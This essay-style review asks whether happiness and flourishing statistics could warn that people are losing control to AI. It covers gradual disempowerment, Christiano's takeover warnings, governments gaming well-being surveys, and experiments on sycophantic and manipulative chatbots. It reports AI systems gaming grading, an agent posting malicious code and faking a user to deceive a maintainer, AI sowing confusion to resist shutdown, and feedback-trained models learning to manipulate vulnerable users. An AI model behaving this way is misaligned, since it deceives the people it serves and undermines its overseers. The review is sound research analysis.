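In Christiano's scenario, the indicators improve because machines exploit them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control in which many of the indicators could be accurate. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to function.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI systems did the work, businesses would have less reason to make what people want. In culture, very destructive ideas have tended to die out because the communities that adopted them failed. Ideas that machines create and spread could survive the ruin of the people who believe them.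 Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that lives on the profits of AI.

This could happen without any AI system planning it, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't. Remedies in one area can also do damage in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

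Measures of flourishing might improve greatly for a long time while people lose control of their future. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment", in which people remain rich but their share of influence shrinks. They expect this stage to bring GDP growth, less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, and human art might flourish as never before. Even wages could mislead, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

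Under absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people might be unable to afford food, land or energy because AI systems could make more profitable use of the same resources. Death rates and incomes would show this clearly, but by then the people reading the statistics might have no power to act on them.

A metric could stay accurate and still give no warning that people are losing control of their future, because it records how they live now, not whether they could change it. Even the main index of the Global Flourishing Study has no question about whether a person's choices affect what governments or companies do. This leaves out part of flourishing if having a say in the future is one of its parts. Even if having a say only helps protect the other parts, the index omits what is most likely to predict whether they will last.

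### Measuring who is in control

The obvious remedy is to measure influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content AI produces and how deep people's relationships with AI are. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

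Most of these figures measure adoption. The online note *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that adoption doesn't distinguish helpful use from loss of control. A programmer who lets AI write all the code may be more powerful than before. Likewise, the United Arab Emirates' target of moving half of its federal operations to AI agents measures how much work the agents would do, but not whether ministers would still decide what that work is for. Kulveit and colleagues list this problem among their open research questions.

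To tell the difference, the note suggests interviewing people who use AI in a particular job, or asking them directly whether they feel in control, although those answers would have the same weaknesses as answers about satisfaction. It also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do, because even a very powerful tool gives people little power if they don't know what it will do. Similarly, an artist who can carry out a particular vision has more control than one who picks the best of twenty machine-generated images.

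The most practical suggestion is to test whether human overseers are rubber-stamping AI decisions. Suppose an official in the imagined country approves 1,000 AI decisions on benefits each week, and auditors secretly add 20 that are plainly wrong. An official who stops 18 of them is still exercising judgement, but if the official stops only one, the AI system is in effect making the decisions. A reply to the note points out that such tests mostly find the failures that testers expect. They can miss an official who spots an error but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an agency that takes months to act on a correct warning. The test also wouldn't show whether citizens could change the rules that the official applies.

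### Could people lose power and still live well?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that people in general would lose control. People would still own the companies and machines, so the income would go to them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. As long as people had the money, they would also decide which films and ideas succeeded. The critique considers it far more likely that a few owners and officials would end up with most of the power. It also asks how heads of government with truthful AI advisers could lose control without noticing, and suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

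This is a serious challenge to the claim that everyone would lose power, but a weaker one to the worry about measures, because average income and satisfaction could rise even if a few hundred people controlled the country. The critique also describes how its reassurance might fail. People might come to prefer AI advisers that flatter them and play down distant dangers. They might also dismiss careful studies showing that those advisers are less truthful. Meanwhile, the advisers could become more accurate on everything users can check, which would make them seem more trustworthy.

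Other critics accept that people may lose relative power but deny that this must be bad. Aristocrats lost much of their influence during the industrial revolution, but they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people lived better. Every individual today is far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most people aren't afraid, because laws protect them. These critics add that handing decisions to AI systems whose real goal is to benefit people could be wise, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

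How convincing this is depends mainly on whether the protection would last. Laws protect the weak today in societies that need the cooperation of ordinary people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. In the worst of the possible outcomes Clarke lists, people slowly die out, as some insects do now. In another, they are free of disease and ageing but spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds that they don't find rewarding. Life expectancy would be very high in that outcome, and satisfaction scores might be too. In the best outcome, people keep correcting the proxies and lead fairly worthwhile lives with the help of AI.

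### Christiano in 2026

Christiano discussed the loss of control again in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, an annual series hosted by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He gave the lectures in Toronto over three evenings, from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September, he said in a statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

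Christiano told an audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems with their own goals would run the world as people do now, and a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but says that even if nobody did, a takeover would end human self-determination.

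Proxies are still part of his explanation. As Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’*, the lectures warned that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project, then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

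He also sees ambiguity as more dangerous than he did in 2019, when he described it mostly as a side effect of good statistics. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he now expects that an AI system resisting a shutdown could also create confusion on purpose, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. He wants developers to stop training bigger models until they have reliable ways to slow down later.

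In an interview a week after the lectures (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said that risk assessment was probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. This is one well-informed researcher's judgement, not the output of a model that others can check. If he is even roughly right about the timing, the lag in well-being statistics is a problem that better questions wouldn't solve. The World Happiness Report averages three years of answers, so the ranking published after a takeover could consist mostly of answers people gave before it.

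## Do happiness scores stay honest once governments aim at them?

Bhutan was the first country to make its people's happiness an official goal. Its king began to speak of "gross national happiness" in the 1970s, and its 2008 constitution commits the state to promoting the conditions for it. Other governments later took up the idea. In Britain, David Cameron had the Office for National Statistics start surveying well-being after he became prime minister in 2010. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister of state for happiness in 2016. New Zealand presented a "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019, for which ministers had to show how their spending plans would serve goals such as better mental health. A score good enough for one of these purposes may not be good enough for another.

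### What governments do with the scores

The simplest thing a government can do with happiness scores is collect and publish them. Average life satisfaction in Britain rose from 7.42 in 2011–12 to 7.66 in 2019–20, then fell sharply during the pandemic. Bourne (2023), in *Surveying Wellbeing Was Meant to Offer Answers*, attributes some of the rise to ageing, because people aged 65 to 84 are among the happiest and their share of the population grew. Bourne opposed the surveys from the start and complains that politicians soon stopped caring about the results. That neglect may have protected the figures from manipulation. In 2023 life satisfaction was still at a level last seen around 2014, which a government rigging the survey would probably not have allowed.

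Governments can also use the scores to put a price on things that nobody buys, such as quiet. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, mention the British Treasury's 2021 guidance on judging public spending, the Green Book, as an example of policy that draws on well-being scales. Suppose heavy aircraft noise lowers people's life satisfaction by 0.1, other things being equal, and satisfaction rises by 0.4 for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. The extra income that would make up for the noise is then

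e^(0.1/0.4) − 1 ≈ 0.28

so a resident who lives with the noise needs 28% more income to be as satisfied as one who doesn't. Researchers have priced floods, droughts and terrorism in a similar way. The results can vary a lot. Odermatt and Stutzer cite one European study in which a percentage point of unemployment does as much harm as 1.7 points of inflation, and another, covering more countries and years, in which it does as much harm as more than five.

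The most ambitious use of happiness scores is to make their total the goal of government. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, Stutzer (2019) quotes a proposal by the economist Paul Frijters and colleagues for officials considering a new regulation to "simply add up its effects on happiness" for the whole population. Several governments have called happiness a prime goal, but none of the four described here decides its policies by such a sum.

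### Why a happiness target might ruin the measure

Stutzer rejects that proposal, as do two other economists, Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), Frey and Gallus consider answers to happiness surveys no worse than figures on imports or national income, as long as people have no reason to distort them. But they argue that once a government makes a national happiness index its main goal, both the respondents and the people who run the survey have such a reason. This is another case of Goodhart's law, caused partly by the respondents themselves.

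A left-wing voter under a right-wing government may report being less satisfied than she is to show disapproval, and a supporter of the government may report being more satisfied. They can lie without penalty because nobody else can observe how satisfied they are. Frey and Gallus accept that they can't predict whether the average would end up too high or too low. If 45% of people added half a point and 40% subtracted half a point, the average would move by only 0.025 points. The danger is greater when everyone has the same reason to lie. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, imagine a state that gives more support to its unhappier regions, so every resident would gain from a low regional score.

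The government has more opportunities to distort the scores, and few of them require outright fraud. It could hold the interviews in spring or on Valentine's Day. It could leave out prisoners and the mentally ill, who tend to give low ratings, and include visitors. It could send reminders to people who hadn't responded in contented districts but not in those with high unemployment. It could discard very low answers as insincere, and if the results were still disappointing, it could replace the index with a new one and call it better. In *Political economy of happiness*, Frey and Gallus (2013) even consider a government that hands out a pill to raise people's spirits. They think this is less outlandish than it sounds, since many people already take alcohol and other drugs for that purpose.

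### What the evidence supports

British unemployment figures offer a precedent. Frey and Stutzer recount that in the 1980s the government switched its headline count from people registered as unemployed to people claiming benefits. After that, every reform that made benefits harder to get also lowered the official unemployment figure. Critics listed numerous changes that affected the count, all but one of which lowered it.

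So a democratic government will distort a statistic that matters to its survival, but this doesn't show that any government has distorted a happiness index. Frey, Gallus and Stutzer take their examples from unemployment, inflation, national income and public debt, and Frey and Gallus acknowledge that there is little research on how far governments manipulate even those. Their prediction about happiness scores rests on incentives, which are real but can't be used to estimate how large the distortion would be.

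Evidence about citizens is also thin. *Political Differences in Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction* used ladder answers from 6,536 Americans polled between 2002 and 2010, and found Republicans more sensitive than Democrats to the political climate. Some of them may have changed their answers to make a political point, but they may equally have been honest and felt worse about their lives when politics went against them. To tell these apart, a researcher could follow a government's supporters and opponents before and after it adopted a happiness target. If people answer strategically, the gap between the two groups' scores should widen when the target is adopted, even if nothing else changes.

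Citizens might lie in happiness surveys to influence policy. Defenders of the scores rightly point out that a selfish person has almost nothing to gain by this, because in a survey of 1,000 people, answering 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by 0.007, which won't change any policy. But millions of people vote even though one vote almost never decides an election, and giving a false answer takes less effort than going to a polling station. A union or a regional party could also persuade thousands of people to give low answers together, which could lower the average enough to affect policy.

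The obvious protection against government manipulation is a survey that the government doesn't run. Frey and Stutzer accept that happiness surveys are cheap enough for outsiders to repeat any that look rigged, but governments can also afford to commission rival surveys until voters don't know which to believe. An outside firm can't help much if people want to mislead every interviewer. Stutzer knows of no "incentive-compatible" way to measure well-being, meaning one in which honesty serves the respondent's own interests. Economists can design an auction that does this by having the highest bidder win but pay only the second-highest bid, so that bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Nobody has found an equivalent for happiness surveys, where respondents don't pay for their answers and nobody can check them.

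### Answers given under fear

Frey and Gallus limit their analysis to democracies, where people can usually admit to being unhappy without getting into trouble. Under a harsher government, people may give high answers out of fear. To estimate how many people hide their views, researchers compare answers to direct and indirect questions, usually in a list experiment. A random half of the sample sees three harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true for them. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president." If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people support the president, though no one has had to say so individually. If 85% say yes when asked directly, about 25% of the population seems to be pretending.

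The results vary between countries. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), by Timothy Frye and colleagues, used list experiments run in Russia in early 2015. It estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that his popularity was largely genuine. In China, direct surveys routinely find that over 90% of citizens support the government, but *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Carter, Carter and Schick, used list experiments and put support for the Communist Party between 50% and 70%.

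List experiments can also make support look lower than it is, because people who count carelessly may report too few items from the longer list. When Frye's team repeated its work some years later, it found a larger gap, but tests with other public figures suggested that the method might have caused part of it.

These studies asked about rulers and ruling parties. Life satisfaction is a safer subject, so fear probably distorts answers about it less, at least until a government makes happiness the measure of its own success and a low answer becomes a criticism of the government. In the imagined country, where residents suspect that the system deciding their benefits also reads their survey answers, a researcher could put "I am satisfied with my life" on the longer list. This could work even if the system did read every answer, because a count of two doesn't show which two statements a person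 meant. It would stop working if the system could predict which of the harmless statements were true of each resident.

### How to raise a score without changing a life

A government might be able to raise its scores without frightening anyone, by changing the questions that come before the ladder question. In 2008 Gallup was interviewing 1,000 Americans a night about their well-being. It was an election year, so Gallup began each interview with political questions, such as whom people would vote for, and asked the ladder question straight afterwards. In January 2009 it dropped the political questions for a random half of the sample. The half who still got them placed themselves about 0.6 of a step lower on the ladder.

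That effect is very large, given that unemployed Americans placed themselves only about 0.8 of a step lower than full-time workers. The economist Angus Deaton, who analysed the problem with Gallup, calculated that the job losses and lower incomes of the financial crisis should have reduced the national average by about 0.06 of a step, a tenth of the effect of asking about politics. An official could therefore hide a severe recession's effect on the average by moving one block of questions.

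Gallup estimated a smaller effect for 2008 as a whole and corrected its records. The correction raised that year's average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%. To reduce the effect in later surveys, interviewers began in April 2009 to ask people whether they were satisfied with their personal lives before asking about the ladder, and the gap shrank to less than 0.1. In the uncorrected data, the day of that change looked like the biggest improvement in Americans' lives in three years.

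Gallup could find the fault because it had randomly split a huge sample. A statistical office that benefited from high scores could reorder its questions without saying so, or switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews, which the OECD has found to raise ratings. Outsiders can detect both changes if the office publishes its questionnaires and interview methods.

A change in what people mean by the numbers, which researchers call scale norming, is much harder to detect. Mark Fabian, who studies well-being, gives the example of a woman with long COVID who had come to use the scale in a completely different way. She could still see that her life was worse than before, and only her reporting had changed. Researchers who assume that everyone's scale stays fixed would take a steady score as a sign that she had adapted to her illness. Fabian thinks this assumption leads them to overestimate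 how well people adapt.

One check is to ask people to rate their past again. Suppose someone said 7 last year, says 7 now, and remembers last year as a 9. Either the scale has shifted or the memory is wrong. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) mentions Caspar Kaiser's use of remembered satisfaction to allow for differences in how people use the scale. Another method is to ask people to recall the best and worst times of their lives, then place the present between them. Fabian thinks this may work well for judging a particular treatment, such as a transplant, but less well for young people or those in poor countries. He thinks they ought to be able to compare their lives with possibilities they haven't experienced.

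### Would different labels reverse the ranking?

Averages can mislead even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. An answer of 8 is better than a 6, and a 6 is better than a 4, but an average also assumes that the two gaps are equal. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed how much can depend on assumptions of this kind. Take three people from each of two invented towns:

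| Town | Answers | Average | Average if an 8 is worth 10 | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 |
| Barton | 4, 5, 8 | 5.67 | 6.33 | 5 |

Ashby is happier on the usual calculation. But if the step from 7 to 8 is three times as large as the others, so that an 8 counts as 10, a 9 as 11 and a 10 as 12, Barton is happier, even though the answers stay in the same order. The survey alone can't show which set of numbers is right.

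The ranking can flip because Barton has more people than Ashby near the bottom and also more near the top. If Ashby had at least as large a share of people as Barton at or above every step, no relabelling could put Barton ahead. Relabelling also can't change which town has the higher median, or middle answer.

Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible. They also tested the assumption that different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it. The problem is worse when a survey offers only a few options. In a Purdue University (2019) release, Bond explains that people who choose the same broad category may differ in how intensely they feel, which the studies can't measure.

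In *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, the Happier Lives Institute replies that there is good reason to reject the assumptions Bond and Lang depend on. People who rate their lives from 0 to 10 probably treat the steps as roughly equal, since that is the obvious way to read such a scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur found in experiments that most people come close to doing this. They then reproduced 73 papers on well-being, with more than 28,000 estimates, to see how many results could be reversed by relabelling the answers with different numbers. When they allowed any relabelling that kept the answers in order, about 60% of results could be reversed. This fell to about 25% when they allowed only relabellings consistent with how people actually use scales.

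Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of unevenness runs from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The relabelling that put Barton ahead scores about 0.17, but one that scores just over 0.04 would be enough, and they regard even scales at 0.1 as fairly close to a straight line. Relabelling can therefore easily reverse a small difference between averages when one group's answers are more spread out than the other's. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments hold up much better. The findings that unemployment lowers happiness and income raises it are fairly secure, but the ratio between the two effects changes a great deal under plausible relabellings. This is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which depends on such ratios. The 28% in the aircraft noise example could be far too high or far too low even if the survey was perfectly honest.

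A national trend is more reliable if people have moved up throughout the scale. If the imagined country's average rose from 6.5 to 8.0 because the share of residents at or above each step grew, no relabelling of the steps could turn the rise into a fall. But this holds only if residents meant the same things by their answers in both years, and Fabian's example shows that they may not have.

### The procedural alternative

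Frey and Stutzer want governments to keep studying happiness, but to use the results to help citizens choose basic rules, such as how to hold referendums or share power with local government. Citizens would agree on these rules before anyone knows who will gain from a particular decision. In Switzerland, for example, people report higher satisfaction in cantons where citizens have more rights to propose laws and vote on them. The difference is larger for citizens than for foreign residents, who live with the same laws but can't vote, so Frey and Stutzer infer that people value taking part as well as getting good results.

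The Swiss evidence is a correlation, and cantons differ in other ways. Stutzer also cites an experiment that randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by direct vote. The two methods led to similar projects, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice. A government that only tried to maximise happiness scores would give people no such say. Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and Public Choice*, object that such a government would reduce citizens to "metric stations".

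To protect the scores, Frey and Stutzer suggest that an institution as independent as a central bank should collect them, and that surveys should have no direct link to particular policies. Frey and Gallus would publish many different indicators, because a government would find it harder to manipulate all of them than just one. These are sensible precautions, but Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well they work.

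They also have a drawback: if scores stay trustworthy only while little depends on them, a government has to be careful about acting on what it learns. Britain has kept its scores out of most decisions, and Bourne complains that nobody there has even tried to find out why satisfaction rose through a decade of weak growth and political turmoil.

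## Can AI change how people feel about their lives without improving them?

A government that wants higher happiness scores can reorder the survey questions or hold the interviews in a good week. An AI adviser that residents talk to every day might raise the scores by changing the residents themselves. It could do this in several ways, which are easy to confuse because people say they are satisfied in each case.

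Experiments have repeatedly shown that people enjoy talking to AI, feel understood by it and rate it highly. But trials lasting a few weeks have mostly found no increase in people's satisfaction with their lives, which is what would raise a national average. An AI adviser can also change the standards by which people judge their lives, so that they rate the same life differently. One careful experiment found signs of this, but the standards seem to have risen, which left people less satisfied. Nobody has yet shown that AI can make people content by teaching them to expect less. Using that to explain the imagined country's rise from 6.5 to 8.0 is an extrapolation, though there are reasons to take it seriously.

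### How training on approval can teach influence

Training a chatbot on people's ratings makes it give more of the kinds of answers they approve of. Suppose a student asks whether her essay is good. She might approve of a useful correction, undeserved praise, or a clever argument that the essay's faults don't matter. The training data would contain the same thumbs-up in each case. A chatbot can therefore learn to influence the people who rate it, without anyone intending this or the chatbot planning it.

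*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An inspector who read the conversations of 50 random users would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing every vulnerable user.

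Researchers have since studied real users, and their findings are milder. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations daily. Including moderate risks of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software. False beliefs mostly came from flattery, such as when users asked Claude to confirm that relatives and officials were conspiring against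 them and it did.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. Users could therefore rate a conversation highly when they hadn't noticed that it harmed them.

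This doesn't mean that Anthropic's training pushes Claude to mislead people. Sharma's team used a standard reward model, which stands in for human raters, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones. The classifiers were applied to one conversation at a time, so the study couldn't track what users did afterwards, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed.

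### Whose preferences should count?

An AI system that can change what a person wants has to serve either the person as they were or the person as they have become, and the two may disagree. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In the usual model of an AI system, a fixed reward function R scores each action. The paper replaces R with R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and when θ changes, the same action can get a different score.

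Their main example has a man called Bob and only two states of mind. Each day a system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leaves him alone, which returns him to normal. Normal Bob scores a day of conspiracy theories at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. Let a day of being left alone be worth 0 to normal Bob, and let the system run for ten days, starting with Bob in his normal state:

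| Whose scores count | Theories every day | Bob left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

If a system converts Bob, the sum of his daily scores is 100 lower after the first day than if it had left him alone, equal after the second and higher from the third onwards. A system that maximises this sum over three days or more therefore does best by converting him. A yearly life satisfaction survey works like the top row, because it records how people judge their lives at the time they answer. A system that tried to maximise the sum of the survey's yearly averages would have the same incentive.

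Going by Bob's original preferences solves this case but not others. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he liked, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to lose interest. In another example, which Carroll's team adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one once he got there. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

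The mathematics also doesn't settle which Bob is right. The same table would seem to describe a good teacher if the conspiracy theories were novels and Bob were a boy who dislikes reading until someone gets him started. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by their own standards, as if it had done nothing, and in Bob's case no action meets that test.

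Economists usually treat what people choose as evidence of what is good for them. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that this evidence weakens once a system can satisfy wants it helped create. Survey answers have the same weakness if the system also helped form the opinions they record.

### Wanting more without liking more

These arguments concern a system's incentives. To learn how chatbots affect people, researchers have randomly assigned volunteers to different versions and followed them for weeks.

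*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by directly adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to befriend the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

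At first people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. But users of the friendly versions showed more attachment. Across the month, they were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also nearly 6 points higher. Psychologists describe this pattern as wanting something more without liking it more, and it is common in addiction. Among individual users, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters.

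None of this made people noticeably better or worse off. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, users of the friendly and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. If the same were true of life satisfaction, and its standard deviation were about 2 points on the usual scale, the friendly versions could have raised it by at most about 0.1 points, compared with the 1.5 points gained in the imagined country. The comparison is rough, because that country's residents use AI far more and for years, and because nobody had trained Llama to raise life satisfaction. Still, people enjoyed these conversations and wanted to repeat them, and a company that tracked only ratings and return visits would have considered the friendly versions a success.

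Kirk's team also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that attempts to befriend the user increased by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was friendlier than an unadjusted Llama but less friendly than the moderate setting that produced the most attachment. The team suspects that models are becoming friendlier because companies train them on people's reactions to single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing.

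### Flattery and the standards people set for friends

The best evidence that AI can shift standards comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 1,364 American adults in four groups over three weeks. People in three groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a different version for each group: one affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The fourth group had no AI conversations.

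People who talked to the flattering version became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who talked to the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They spent just as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points better understood by other people than by the AI, while the gap in the neutral group was 0.56 points. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that effortless understanding from a machine raises the standard that friends and family have to meet.

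Their statistics fit this explanation, since the narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction, but something else could have caused both. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure in the study. The study also used dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so that flattery would make a difference. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) adds that the main results compare two kinds of chatbot, not using a chatbot with using none.

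If Ibrahim's explanation is right, a well-being survey would show a decline even though people's friends treated them no worse than before. Induced contentment would be the reverse, but the explanation suggests that a few weeks of conversation can raise people's standards, and conversation could presumably lower them too. An adviser might do this by repeatedly comparing a user's job or marriage with worse ones, but these trials didn't test anything like that.

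In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 500 people tried all three versions unlabeled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Their main reasons were that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Do people do what AI suggests?

To change how people judge their lives, an adviser would need some influence over what they do and believe. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 British adults a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions,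 so part of the 75.6% may just reflect how readily people say yes to such a question. More than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice. Letting the chatbot see personal information about the user raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice didn't make people's lives noticeably better. Well-being dipped just after the advice conversations, and weeks later it was no different from that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

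AI can also shift opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme, or made them less willing to consider their own part in a quarrel. In Kirk's trial, a month with a friendly version strengthened people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no clear effect. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it poorly.

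These experiments changed what people did, or what they thought about politics, quarrels and machines, but none persuaded people that their own lives were going better than they had thought. Luettgau, Kirk and Ibrahim also used models from 2024, which are much weaker than today's best. Newer models could be more persuasive, though developers can also train them to flatter less.

### Loneliness

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with AI companions must have had human friends too.

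The link between AI companions and loneliness doesn't show that the companions cause it. Lonely people have more reason to want a companion, and an unhappy home could make a teenager both lonely and more likely to confide in a chatbot. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), the young people's well-being was more closely linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to their online habits.

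Random assignment can deal with this problem, but only if some people go without AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial of text and voice chatbots in which people who used them longer each day tended to be lonelier and socialise less. Ruan and colleagues point out that no group in that trial went without chatbots.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and were still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Few of them had been using ChatGPT mainly for company;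 84.4% said they used it most for productivity. Without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to it.

The evidence isn't overwhelming. A difference this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time if giving up AI had no effect, and participants knew whether they had given it up, which may have affected their answers. But the experiment rules out the explanation that lonelier people had chosen to use more AI. It also suggests how AI could harm its users while leaving them satisfied with it. Someone who gets a quick answer from ChatGPT has no reason to complain, and may not notice that they would once have asked a colleague and stayed to talk.

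### When AI support helps

Talking to a chatbot can also make people feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week were less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so taking part in the study probably explains some of the improvement. But on most days the chatbot users were less lonely than the controls. This is compatible with Kirk's results, in which friendly versions improved people's mood right after a conversation but didn't change their mental health over the month, though even brief relief has some value to a lonely person.

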